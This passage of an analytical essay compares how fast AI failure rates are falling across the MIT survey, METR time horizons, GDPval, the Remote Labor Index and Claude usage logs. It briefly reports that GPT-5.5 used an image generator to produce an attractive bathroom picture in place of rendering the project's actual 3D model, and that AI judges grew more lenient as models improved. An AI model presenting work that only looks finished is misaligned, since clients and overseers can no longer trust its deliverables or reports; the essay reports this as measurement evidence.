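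Their finding concerns task duration, while the projection to 2030 extends a trend over release dates, so it does not show that the MIT trend bends. Their warning about extrapolation still applies. They see no reason in advance to expect tasks longer than METR's to follow the pattern of the existing ones, and the curve could flatten or steepen again. A flexible curve helped them because they had results on both sides of the bend. There are no results yet for models from 2030, so a flexible curve could not reveal a bend that occurs between now and then.

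The same METR results have also supported quite different forecasts. METR reads the growth of time horizons as exponential, while Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid, an S-curve that levels off at a maximum. They argue that gains from larger models and more data had flattened out, and that the introduction of reasoning abilities kept overall progress going for a while. Because there were so few models, they had to judge the curve on the same points they had used to fit it, and they say they aimed to locate the turning point, not to forecast. Nguyen and Fithian, whose data include a model that METR added in May 2026, do not dispute the exponential growth seen so far. Their results do not particularly support the sigmoid, but early growth on an S-curve also looks exponential.

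### What the confidence bands leave out

The shaded 90% bands around the MIT projections look reassuringly narrow. Mertens and colleagues calculate them from a single source of uncertainty, the standard error of the yearly gain in log-odds. (A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if someone repeated the survey with new participants.)

The April version put the yearly gain in log-odds at 0.369, with a standard error of 0.038, which gives a 90% range of about 0.31 to 0.43. In January 2026, the median task needed another 3.6 in log-odds to reach 99%. Gaining that much would take 8.3 years at the top of the range and 11.8 at the bottom, so the date falls between spring 2034 and late 2037. The larger July dataset should narrow the range, but uncertainty in the yearly gain, the only kind the bands include, is enough to shift the 99% date by years.

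The bands leave out error in the starting level, in the effect of task duration, and in how strictly the graders scored. They also hold only if the logistic curve is correct and the pace never changes. An error in any of these could move the 99% date by more than the uncertainty the bands include.

The standard error also doesn't fully account for the choice of models. Because each participant graded five answers, Mertens and colleagues adjust it for grades that come from the same person, but not for answers that come from the same model. The trend is based on only about 20 leading models, so one unusually good or bad release near either end of the period could change its slope, however many people graded that model's answers. Mertens and colleagues did repeat the analysis with an even smaller set of leading models, and got similar results.

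### Whether "upper bound" is the right name

Mertens and colleagues call the projection an upper bound because they expect progress to slow down. Computing power may become too expensive to keep scaling up, and improvements in chips and algorithms may weaken. If the pace can only fall, projecting the recent pace forward gives the highest success rate to expect in 2030 and the earliest date for 99%. The term "upper bound" therefore depends on a forecast about the pace that cannot be tested with the survey. They give reasons to expect a slowdown but no argument that progress could not speed up.

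Even if there is a limit on how fast success rates can rise, the rates themselves could be higher than the survey found, because its models worked without tools and had only one try. Suppose better instructions, a web search and a second try would together have doubled the odds of success on the median task in January 2026, raising the success rate from 73% to 84%. Doubling the odds adds 0.69 to the log-odds, the same as 1.7 years of progress. With no change in the yearly gain, the success rate would then be 97% instead of 93% in January 2030 and would reach 99% in early 2033.

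The doubling is hypothetical. Real work can also be harder than the survey's self-contained scenarios, so a company whose files are scattered over three systems may get much less than 73% from the same model. The projection could be far too high for that company, but the name refers only to a slowdown in AI progress.

The choice of curve can also move the 99% date in either direction. Compared with the logistic curve, a curve that assumes random fatal mistakes puts the date more than two years later, while one that assumes a single working approach is enough puts it more than four years earlier. Because another reasonable curve can give an earlier date, the logistic projection is a bound only for people who accept the logistic curve.

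"Upper bound" is a fair name for a deliberately fast assumption about the pace, but it is misleading if readers take 97% as the most that AI could achieve by 2030, or late 2034 as the earliest possible date for 99%. "Projection at the recent pace" would be more accurate. It would also be easier to check, because the survey's newest models date from August 2025 and the formula already gives a figure for their successors. By that formula, the leading models in October 2026 should give minimally sufficient answers to about 79% of median-length tasks. If a new round of grading under the same conditions put them well above that, the projection would already have failed as an upper bound.

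## Timed software tasks and failure per minute of work

METR's software tests provide a check on the MIT trend without relying on anyone's opinion of an answer. A program scores each attempt, most task durations come from timing people, and the agents can use tools and take many steps instead of writing a single 700-word reply. The results go back to 2019, whereas the MIT trend covers five quarters. But METR's tests cover a much narrower range of work, mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

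### How METR times and scores the tasks

METR put together 170 tasks for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The shortest 66 take a person 1 to 30 seconds. One of these is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. In a nine-minute task, the AI agent must fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In a 56-minute task, it writes a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from examples. In an eight-hour task, it tries to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster. The longest tasks take a person about 30 hours.

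METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the same tasks. It recorded more than 800 attempts (2,529 hours of work) and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's duration. Its researchers estimated the duration of 21 tasks that had no timings. The professionals were slower because they lacked background knowledge of each task. When METR tried its method on fixes to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. If that ratio held generally, an insider would need 3 to 12 minutes for a one-hour task.

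Each agent attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a pass or a fail. The 50% horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. They doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons doubled at nearly the same pace, every 204 days, though models reached 80% success on tasks of a given length later than they reached 50%.

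### Horizons that outgrew the tests

Early in 2026 METR switched to Time Horizon 1.1, a larger set of 228 tasks that includes more long tasks and leaves out some flawed ones. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, calculates that horizons on this version grow about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year means a doubling every 3.6 months. The calculations below round the recent doubling time to four months and use seven months for the older one.

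METR then found a mistake in its curve fitting. Correcting it in March lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). After the correction, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon published until then, at 11 hours 59 minutes. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The log on METR's page listed no later update as of 6 October 2026, when Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took figures from METR's data file.

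The long horizons are unreliable because the tests contain few long tasks. When METR left out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a few machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 had done much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks. Even without such problems, the confidence interval around a horizon often runs from half the estimate to double it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* points out that an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts every model's horizon in the same direction, so the growth rate is more trustworthy than any single horizon.

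METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. It expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, but because it cannot measure the 99% horizon, any figure has to come from a theory about how success depends on task length.

### A constant chance of failure per minute

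The simplest such theory is Ord's constant chance of failure per minute of human task time. Each extra minute multiplies the success rate by the same factor, so it falls exponentially with length, and an agent's half-life is its 50% horizon. Writing T₅₀ for that horizon:

success rate on a task of t minutes = (1/2)^(t/T₅₀)

To find the horizon for any other success rate p, one solves the formula for t:

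horizon at success rate p = T₅₀ × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The 80% success horizon is 0.223 divided by 0.693, or 0.32, of the 50% horizon. As a check, three stretches of work with 80% success each have a combined success rate of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The 99% horizon is 0.01005 divided by 0.693, or 1/69, of the 50% horizon, which Ord rounds to 1/70.

If T₅₀ doubles every seven months, the model also predicts how many months after the 50% horizon each of the other horizons will reach a given task length.

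| Success rate | Horizon as a share of T₅₀ | Delay, seven-month doubling | Delay, four-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 11 months | 7 months |
| 90% | 0.15 | 19 months | 11 months |
| 99% | 1/69 | 3.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 5.5 years | 3.1 years |

Beyond 99%, each further nine of reliability shortens the horizon tenfold. Making up for that takes 3.3 doublings, or 23 months at the older pace, which matches Ord's rule that each further nine takes about two more years. If the horizon doubled every four months, each nine would take 13 months. On the MIT projection, each takes about 5.6 years.

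The model also predicts that when failures are rare, the failure rate on a task is roughly 0.69 × t/T₅₀, so each doubling of the horizon halves it. Failure rates on short software tasks would then halve as often as the horizon doubles, every seven months or even every four. Mertens and colleagues estimate a halving time of 2.2 to 2.8 years for their tasks. If Ord is right about software, failure rates there are halving roughly four to eight times as fast.

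### Claude Opus 4.5 and its missing hour

Ord had little data to test the ratios on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. He considered this close enough to the predicted 0.32, given how noisy the results were.

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, fits much worse. Its 50% horizon on METR's original tasks was 4 hours 49 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been about 93 minutes. It was 27 minutes, or 0.09 of the 50% horizon. METR's announcement, reproduced in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, gave the 50% figure a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. According to Metavert, the estimate hardly changed on the newer tasks (about 4.9 hours), but the interval narrowed to 2.7–10.4 hours.

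Two other curves can match both the 50% and the 80% figure exactly. One is METR's own, which is called log-logistic because the log-odds of success fall in a straight line with the logarithm of task length. The other is a Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts. It extends Ord's model with a shape parameter, κ, that lets the failure rate per minute change as a task goes on:

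success rate = e^(−(t/λ)^κ)

Here λ sets the time scale. If κ is 1, the failure rate per minute is constant, as in Ord's model. If κ is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the next. Opus 4.5's two horizons give a κ of 0.48.

The table applies each curve to Opus 4.5. The last column assumes that horizons double every four months from November 2025 and that each curve keeps its shape.

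| Curve | 99% horizon | Horizon growth needed per further nine | Time per further nine | 99% horizon reaches one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate (from the 50% figure alone) | 4 minutes | 10-fold | 13 months | Early 2027 |
| Log-logistic | 7 seconds | 51-fold | 23 months | Late 2028 |
| Weibull | 2.5 seconds | 124-fold | 28 months | Mid-2029 |

If either of the lower two curves is right, each additional nine of reliability still takes about two years or more, even though horizons now double much faster than when Ord wrote. If horizons still doubled every seven months, the dates in the last column would be early 2028, early 2031 and early 2032.

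It would be strange for an agent to handle half of all five-hour programming tasks but be 99% reliable only on tasks lasting a few seconds, and there are good reasons to doubt the figures. METR read both the 50% and 80% horizons off a single fitted curve, rather than observing 80% success on 27-minute tasks. A few failures on trivial tasks can change that curve a lot, because a log-logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks and can fit those failures only by becoming flatter everywhere. A commenter on the Opus 4.5 announcement noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had passed every task shorter than a minute, and suggested that Opus 4.5 would have had a far longer 80% horizon if it had done the same.

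METR tested this effect on Opus 4.6 by counting every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The 80% horizon thus rose from about a tenth of the 50% horizon to more than a fifth.

Errors in the task durations also flatten the curve. METR roughly estimates that correcting them would cut the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30% and raise the 80% horizons by about 20%, though it cannot rule out much larger or smaller effects. Applying those changes to Opus 4.5 would raise its ratio from 0.09 to 0.16. So the real ratio is probably well above 0.09, but neither correction alone raises it to Ord's 0.32.

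Reading much into the slope of one model's curve is also risky. METR tried about a dozen ways of fitting success rates and tested each on task families left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model gave the most accurate predictions, which suggests that much of the difference between the models' slopes is noise.

### Whether the failure rate really falls during a task

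In a blog post, Hamilton (2026) compared how well Weibull and logistic curves fit METR's data. Each curve fitted better for seven models, and a combined analysis slightly favoured the logistic. The two curves nearly coincide between 20% and 80% success, where most of the information is. At very high success rates, the Weibull curve gives horizons 10 to 100 times shorter than the logistic curve does. Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 tasks to tell the curves apart at failure rates of around one in 10,000.

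Hamilton's values for κ were all below 1. Leading models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, and the human professionals about 0.37. The chance of failing in the next minute therefore appears to fall as a task goes on, and to fall faster for people than for agents. Hamilton suggests that people are better at correcting their errors. Larger models had lower failure rates overall, but κ showed no clear relation to size, so scaling up might not give models this advantage. He warns against over-interpreting this, because the data are limited and the two parameters are hard to estimate separately.

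Ord had noticed the same human pattern. People succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks. With a constant failure rate, they should have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. He too thought they might be recovering from mistakes. He also suggested that the pattern could arise because the human data mix strong and weak workers, and a mixture of different constant failure rates looks like a single falling rate.

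The same can happen with tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of the tasks and 10 hours on the other half, and fails at a constant rate on each. Its average success rate is 61% on 20-minute tasks, 51% on 40-minute tasks and 47% on one-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate that matched the 20-minute result would predict only 38% at 40 minutes and 23% at one hour. The agent appears to fail less often as a task goes on because almost all the longer tasks it completes are from the easier half.

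Repeated attempts at METR's tasks are evidence for such a mixture. If each minute carried an independent risk, an agent would usually pass some attempts at a task near its 50% horizon and fail others. METR now makes six attempts per task. With independent risks, GPT-5 should have had the same result all six times on only 3% to 7% of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, but it did on about two-thirds of them. Across all models and tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of attempts had the same result every time, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent and METR's curve correct. An agent's success therefore depends much more on which task it gets than on chance during the attempt.

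Their finding that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes is also hard to reconcile with Ord's model, which predicts that an agent that succeeds on 97% of two-minute tasks will succeed on only 63% of 30-minute tasks, which are 15 times as long. As Ord suggests, each task might still have its own constant failure rate. But then an agent's 99% horizon can't be calculated from its average half-life, because the agent always fails some short tasks.

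Error recovery may still matter, and it has clearly improved. METR's researchers read a sample of failed attempts and found that an early GPT-4 model got stuck repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of 31 failures, while OpenAI's later o1 did so in 2 of 32. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early. But the average success curves cannot show how much of the falling failure rate is due to better recovery, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape.

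If failures occur at random, every task a company automates carries some risk until the models improve. But if failures cluster in certain tasks, the company could find the tasks that the agent does dependably and hand those over now, while the average success rate is still far below 99%.

### Why a faster-growing horizon can remove fewer failures

The time horizon in the MIT data doubles every 2.7 months, faster than even the recent pace in METR's tests, yet failures fall much more slowly in the MIT survey. This is because success rates decline much less steeply with task length in the MIT data, so each doubling of the horizon reduces failures by much less.

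Newer models raise the success curve, and the horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%. On a steep curve, a small rise moves that point only slightly to the right. On a nearly flat curve, the same small rise moves it a long way. Mertens and colleagues warn that an almost flat curve could have an extremely short doubling time while hardly any more work became automatable, and for this reason they prefer to measure progress by success rates. In their model:

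horizon doubling time in years = 0.30 × slope / yearly gain in log-odds

The 0.30 is the base-10 logarithm of 2, and the formula uses the absolute value of the slope. For the leading models, the slope is 0.31 and the yearly gain is 0.41, which gives 0.23 years, or 2.7 months. The same formula can be rearranged to give the yearly gain for METR's tasks, using the slope of −1.08 that Mertens and colleagues estimated from METR's data.

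| | MIT survey | METR, seven-month doubling | METR, four-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope per tenfold duration | −0.31 | −1.08 | −1.08 |
| Horizon doublings per year | 4.4 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Log-odds gained per doubling | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Log-odds gained per year | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| Time to cut failures from 40% to 20% | 2.4 years | 1.8 years | 1.0 year |

Halving the failure rate from 40% to 20% requires the horizon to grow about eightfold on METR's tasks and about 1,500-fold on the MIT tasks. The required growth is even larger under the strictest MIT standard, superior answers, where the horizon doubles every 1.6 months but the failure rate takes 3.2 to 4.5 years to halve.

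Horizon doubling times are therefore a poor way to compare progress in different kinds of work. The table's last row is a fairer comparison. It shows a modest gap between the two studies at METR's older pace and a more than twofold gap at the recent one.

### Where the flat slope might come from

Mertens and colleagues suspect that the kind of task explains most of the difference. METR's tasks are fairly deterministic (a program either runs or doesn't), while many of the survey's tasks have no single right answer. Other tests also suggest that the slope depends on the kind of work. Nguyen and Fithian mention that when METR applied its method to questions about videos, the time humans needed was a poor predictor of whether the AI would succeed.

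METR's steeper slope more likely comes from what the models had to produce than from the subject of the work. METR's agents had to deliver something that works, in many dependent steps, while the MIT survey's tasks called for a short piece of text, even when the job would take a person a week. Within the survey, computer and mathematical occupations have a slope of −0.29, almost the same as the survey as a whole. If programming inherently produced a steep slope, that figure should be closer to METR's.

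Grading is the other obvious difference. Random grading mistakes flatten the slope, but graders would have to get nearly one verdict in three wrong to make a true slope of −1.08 look like −0.27 at the survey's 60% success rate. A bias that depends on task length could do this more easily. For example, graders could pass three in ten of the faulty answers to 25-hour tasks and reject about one in six of the good answers to half-hour tasks. Graders could easily pass a plausible but faulty plan for a big project, but they have less obvious reason to be so strict about short tasks, so this bias probably accounts for only part of the gap.

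Errors in the reported durations are a weaker explanation for the difference in slopes. Mertens and colleagues calculated that the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to account for it. METR has checked its own researchers' estimates against timed attempts, and its noise model implies a typical error of about a factor of two. Survey participants may well be less accurate than that, but this explanation requires them to be much less accurate. METR's durations also contain errors that flatten its slope, so accurate durations in both studies would not necessarily bring the slopes together. The survey's lack of very short tasks matters little, since METR's slope is still −0.99 without its shortest tasks.

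Pooling many models into one curve can also make it look flatter than the curve of any single model, because strong models succeed on long tasks while weak ones fail on short ones. Mertens and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each model in the survey and found that, with few exceptions, these were no steeper than the pooled one. But pooling seems to matter in METR's data. The early models typically had an 80% horizon four to six times shorter than their 50% horizon, which implies a slope of between −1.8 and −2.3 for a single model. Even Opus 4.5's unusually flat curve has a slope of −1.35. The pooled slope of −1.08 is probably flatter because it averages over models of very different strength. If so, pooling hides part of the gap between the studies, and failures on METR's tasks are falling faster than the table suggests. With Opus 4.5's slope and a time horizon that doubles every four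 months, cutting the failure rate from 40% to 20% would take about ten months.

That leaves the form of the tasks as the best explanation, though lenient grading of long answers may also contribute. The existing data can't separate the two, because METR's tasks differ from the survey's in both form and grading. METR has found that its agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests score it, so human graders are not always more lenient. Experienced programmers could test this directly by grading the agents' work on METR's tasks with the survey's nine-point scale. The form of the tasks would be responsible for the difference if the slope stayed near −1, and the grading would be responsible if it flattened towards −0.3.

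## Finished deliverables, freelance projects and usage logs

Most office work produces something like a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a floor plan, which somebody can send back, rather than a 700-word answer or a program that passes its tests. AI scores differ sharply between tests built on that kind of work. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from the first half of 2026, did at least as well as a human expert in 84.9% of comparisons on a set of professional tasks, but 6.25% of the time on a set of freelance projects.

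### GDPval: an expert's version against the AI's

The higher figure comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test designed by OpenAI researchers that covers 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned pieces of their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the deliverable the professional produced. The average task takes an expert about seven hours. For the published results, other experts in the same occupation compared AI and human deliverables on 220 of the tasks without being told which was which, typically spending over an hour on each comparison.

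The main measure is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which the grader rated the AI's version at least as good as the human's. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rate in the 2025 paper, 47.6%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9%. If the tasks and graders stayed the same, the share of comparisons the AI lost fell from 52.4% to 15.1% in less than a year, which is almost two halvings.

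Those losses aren't necessarily failures, though. If two equally good accountants prepare the same audit and a third picks the better one, each loses half the time, even though both audits may be usable. Failures can also go uncounted. If the AI and the expert make the same mistake, the result can be a tie, which counts in the AI's favour.

In data collected by Patwardhan and colleagues, GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons with human experts outright, so it lost at most 61% (some may have been ties). When other experts rated a sample of the losing deliverables, they called about 29% of them bad or catastrophic (about 3% were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis). Most of the rest were acceptable but weaker than the human's version. If none of the winning or tied deliverables was bad or catastrophic, at most about 18% of all GPT-5's deliverables were. Its success rate by that standard was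 roughly 82% or higher, even though it beat the expert's version only 39% of the time.

A rising win-or-tie rate doesn't show that a model is nearing perfection either. To reach 100%, a model would have to produce work that no grader ranked below the expert's, and graders differ in taste. Two graders agreed on only 71% of comparisons, and in 23% of the re-rated losses, the second expert preferred the AI's version. A faultless model's rate could therefore stay well below 100%, while a model that wins 95% of the time could still be dangerously wrong in one deliverable out of 50.

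The tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch announcement for its current flagship, leave out GDPval. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, runs an adapted version and reports results in Elo points, a rating system from chess, instead of percentages. It puts Astra about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so on the usual Elo scale Astra would win about 44% of comparisons between the two. It also tested both models on GDP.pdf, a set of questions about professional documents, where an answer has to meet every criterion. Astra did so on 31% of attempts and Sol on 27%. The tasks differ from GDPval's, but the contrast with 84.9% suggests how much scores depend on the standard an answer has to meet.

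GDPval therefore can't be used to estimate how fast failure rates are halving. It provides good evidence that models are improving quickly at professional documents, but only weak evidence about how often they still get one wrong.

### Freelance projects that a client would accept

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, used a measure much closer to a success rate. They bought past work from freelancers, mostly on Upwork, and assembled 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, animation, product design, audio and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's deliverable. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but the means were 28.9 hours and $633 because some took more than 100 hours.

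Three evaluators compare the AI's deliverable with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether it satisfies the brief equally well and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of deliverables that pass. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but almost all deliverables fail, so agreement would be high even by chance. Two evaluators who each passed 3% of deliverables at random would agree 94% of the time.

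At launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. The most common problem was work below a professional standard, which affected 46% of deliverables. 36% were incomplete, as when an agent delivered eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes, and about 18% had corrupt or unusable files.

When MIT FutureTech announced its survey in April 2026, it noted that AI was still failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. This was accurate at the time, as the best published success rate was 4.17%, for Claude Opus 4.6. In July, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported success rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. (The newsletter Import AI (2026) gave the top figure as 16.1% early that month.) The best model still fails on about 84% of projects.

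### A halving time from two points

The Remote Labor Index is the only one of these sources with an unchanged set of tasks and a pass-or-fail standard, so a halving time can at least be calculated. The lowest failure rate fell from 97.5% to 84.2% in about eight months, or 0.67 years:

halving time = 0.67 × ln(2) / ln(97.5/84.2) = 3.2 years

This halving time is slightly longer than the MIT survey's 2.2 to 2.8 years, but progress on freelance projects has been about seven times as fast when measured in log-odds. The best model gained 2.0 in log-odds in those eight months, or about 3.0 a year, while the leading models in the MIT survey gain 0.41 a year. The halving times are similar despite this difference because freelance projects are near the bottom of an S-curve, where nearly everything still fails and even fast progress removes only a small fraction of the failures.

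Which measure one extrapolates makes an enormous difference.

| If this continues from July 2026 | 50% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| Failures halve every 3.2 years | Late 2028 | About 2046 |
| Log-odds rise by 3.0 a year | Early 2027 | Mid-2028 |

Neither row should be read as a forecast, because both rest on only two points. The first point is about six successful projects out of 240, and the second is about 38. If the projects are treated as a random sample, the halving time could be anywhere from a little over two years to about five through chance alone. Stopping at Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, would have given a halving time of roughly 13 years, based on just four more successful projects than at the first point.

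The agents' working conditions also changed. Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, gives a budget of $30 per project for the earlier tests. In the July round, agents had $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, along with up to 24 hours and a desktop with more than 30 professional applications. A second AI agent criticized each draft so that the first could revise it. The leaderboard lists no model under both the old and the new conditions, so nobody can tell how much of the jump came from better models. The whole improvement is real for a client, who cares only about the finished project, but 3.0 a year is probably too high as an estimate of how fast the models themselves are improving.

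### Success in real conversations

Usage logs contain tasks from real users, so researchers don't have to invent realistic ones. Anthropic (2026), which develops Claude, sampled a million conversations from its chat service, Claude.ai, and a million exchanges from its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. All date from one week in November 2025. Claude then answered questions about each anonymized transcript, including how long a person would have needed for the task and whether Claude had completed it successfully.

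By that count, 67% of the Claude.ai conversations succeeded, compared with 49% of the API exchanges. On Claude.ai, the rate was 78% for help with everyday life and 61% for software development. Success rates fall as the estimated time a human would need rises, a pattern Anthropic compares with METR's time horizons. Part of the gap between the two services may exist because Claude.ai users can point out a mistake and get it fixed, whereas each API record holds a single request and reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer job.

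Users choose what to ask, which can bias the success rate in either direction. People stop asking for things they have learned Claude does badly, which raises the rate, but they also bring problems they can't solve alone, which lowers it. The mix of tasks is also far from that of the whole economy, since about a third of Claude.ai conversations and nearly half of API traffic concern computer and mathematical tasks.

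Selection distorts a trend even more. Suppose that four-fifths of requests are easy, with a 75% success rate, and the rest are hard, with a 35% success rate. The overall success rate is 67%. A better model raises these rates to 85% and 50%, and users respond by making half of their requests hard ones. The overall success rate in the log is then 67.5%, almost unchanged, even though the failure rate on easy requests has fallen by two-fifths.

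The other weakness is that Claude grades its own work, and it does so from the transcript alone. The transcript doesn't show what happened afterwards, such as whether the code ran on the customer's machine or a manager rejected the memo. Anthropic compared Claude's classifications with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts and claims only that they are directionally accurate.

The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the freelance projects and tuned it until its pass rate for older models matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. On newer models, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people had passed 6.25% and 8.33% respectively. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom instead of rendering it from its crude, untextured 3D model. Catching that requires opening the 3D model in the right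 software. The judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, but a trend based on its verdicts would have exaggerated the fall in failures, because its errors grew as the models improved. Claude's verdicts on ordinary chats may be more accurate, since many chats are simpler than these projects, but nobody has shown that their accuracy stays constant from one model to the next.

Anthropic has continued the series with *Learning curves* (2026), which covers usage in February 2026, and the *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), which introduced a different sampling rate and a new classifier for what each conversation produces. Usage logs like these cannot yield a failure-rate halving time, because the tasks in them change whenever the users change.

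### Why the success rates are so far apart

| | MIT survey | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Claude usage logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Text of up to 700 words | Documents, slides, spreadsheets and other files | All files for a complete project | Whatever the user wanted |
| Human time per task | Median 2.75 hours | Mean about 7 hours | Median 11.5 hours | Mean 3.1 hours on Claude.ai, by Claude's estimate |
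| Judge | A worker in the occupation | An expert in the occupation | Three trained evaluators | Claude |
| Standard | Usable without edits | No worse than an expert's version | A client would accept it | Task completed |
| Early result | 60%, all models | 47.6% | 2.5% | 67% chat, 49% API |
| Latest 2026 result | 88–97% projected for 2030 | 84.9% | 15.8% | No comparable series |

The kind of output required probably explains most of the gap between GPT-5.5's 84.9% on GDPval and its 6.25% on the freelance projects. GDPval includes some video and design files, but most of its deliverables are documents that a model can write as text or code. The freelance projects more often require 3D models, animation and sound, for which an agent has to operate graphical software and then look at or listen to the result. Mazeika and colleagues found that many failures occurred because agents could not check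 their work this way. The few early successes were mainly in audio editing, image generation, writing and simple data visualization.

Files can also fail in ways that text answers can't. In the GDPval tests, over half of the PDFs that GPT-5 generated contained stray black squares. An employer would reject a report covered in black squares however good the analysis was, but the MIT graders saw only text, so they couldn't have encountered this problem. Some of these failures are evidently easy to fix. A prompt telling GPT-5 to convert its work to images and inspect them removed the squares completely and raised its win rate by five percentage points.

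Missing context is harder to fix. Patwardhan and colleagues cut their requests to 42% of the original length by leaving out details such as where to find a figure in the files or what format the client expected. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out what the task required. All of the tests are easier than real work in this respect. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, conclude that the tasks in both the Index and GDPval are so self-contained that a high score wouldn't imply that AI could take over a whole profession.

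The effect of task length is less clear. Win rates on GDPval are highest for tasks of under two hours and decline steadily after that, and success in Claude's logs also declines with length. On the freelance projects, success stays flat or rises slightly as the time a human needed increases. This casts some doubt on the idea that the MIT survey found a flat slope because it asked only for short texts, since the freelance projects require complete, working deliverables. The Center for AI Safety argues that the type of work matters more than its length, since current models fail to transcribe a short piece of music but finish in minutes some coding that would take a person hours. However, each model had at most 38 successes, so the slope for these projects is not well measured.

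### Why capability is not adoption

Even a model that can do a job may cost more than a freelancer. Fable 5 had a 15.8% success rate and a budget of up to $150 per attempt, so a client who gave it every project could spend as much as $950 for each acceptable result. The average freelancer's price was $633. Most attempts finish under the cap, so the true figure is lower, but it doesn't include the cost of checking which results are acceptable.

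Checking is expensive. In the GDPval data, an expert needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to assess an AI's version. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes, 90 times faster than the expert. Patwardhan and colleagues then considered an expert who tries the model once, checks the result and does the whole task personally if it isn't good enough:

expected time = AI's time + checking time + (1 − acceptance rate) × expert's time

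If the expert accepts GPT-5's work 39% of the time, matching its win rate, the expected time is 360 minutes, and the speed advantage falls from 90-fold to 1.12-fold. With GPT-4o, an older model that won 12.5% of the time, the expert would have been quicker working alone.

The table extends their calculation to higher acceptance rates. The last column shows how much damage one unnoticed failure must cause for checking to be worthwhile. It uses their average costs, $86 for a check and $361 for doing the task by hand, and assumes that a check catches every failure.

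| Acceptance rate | Expected time with checking | Break-even damage per unnoticed failure |
|---|---|---|
| 39% | 360 minutes | $500 |
| 85% | 174 minutes | $930 |
| 99% | 118 minutes | $9,000 |
| 99.9% | 114 minutes | $86,000 |

If somebody checks every deliverable, raising the success rate from 99% to 99.9% saves under four minutes per task, and even a perfect model can't speed the work up more than 3.6-fold. The large savings come from dropping the check, and that decision depends on how much damage a missed error could do. A company could stop checking its product descriptions at 85%, but even 99.9% would not be enough for the prescription checker, where one miss can be fatal. Real thresholds will be less strict than these because checking gets faster with practice and firms can check a sample instead of everything.

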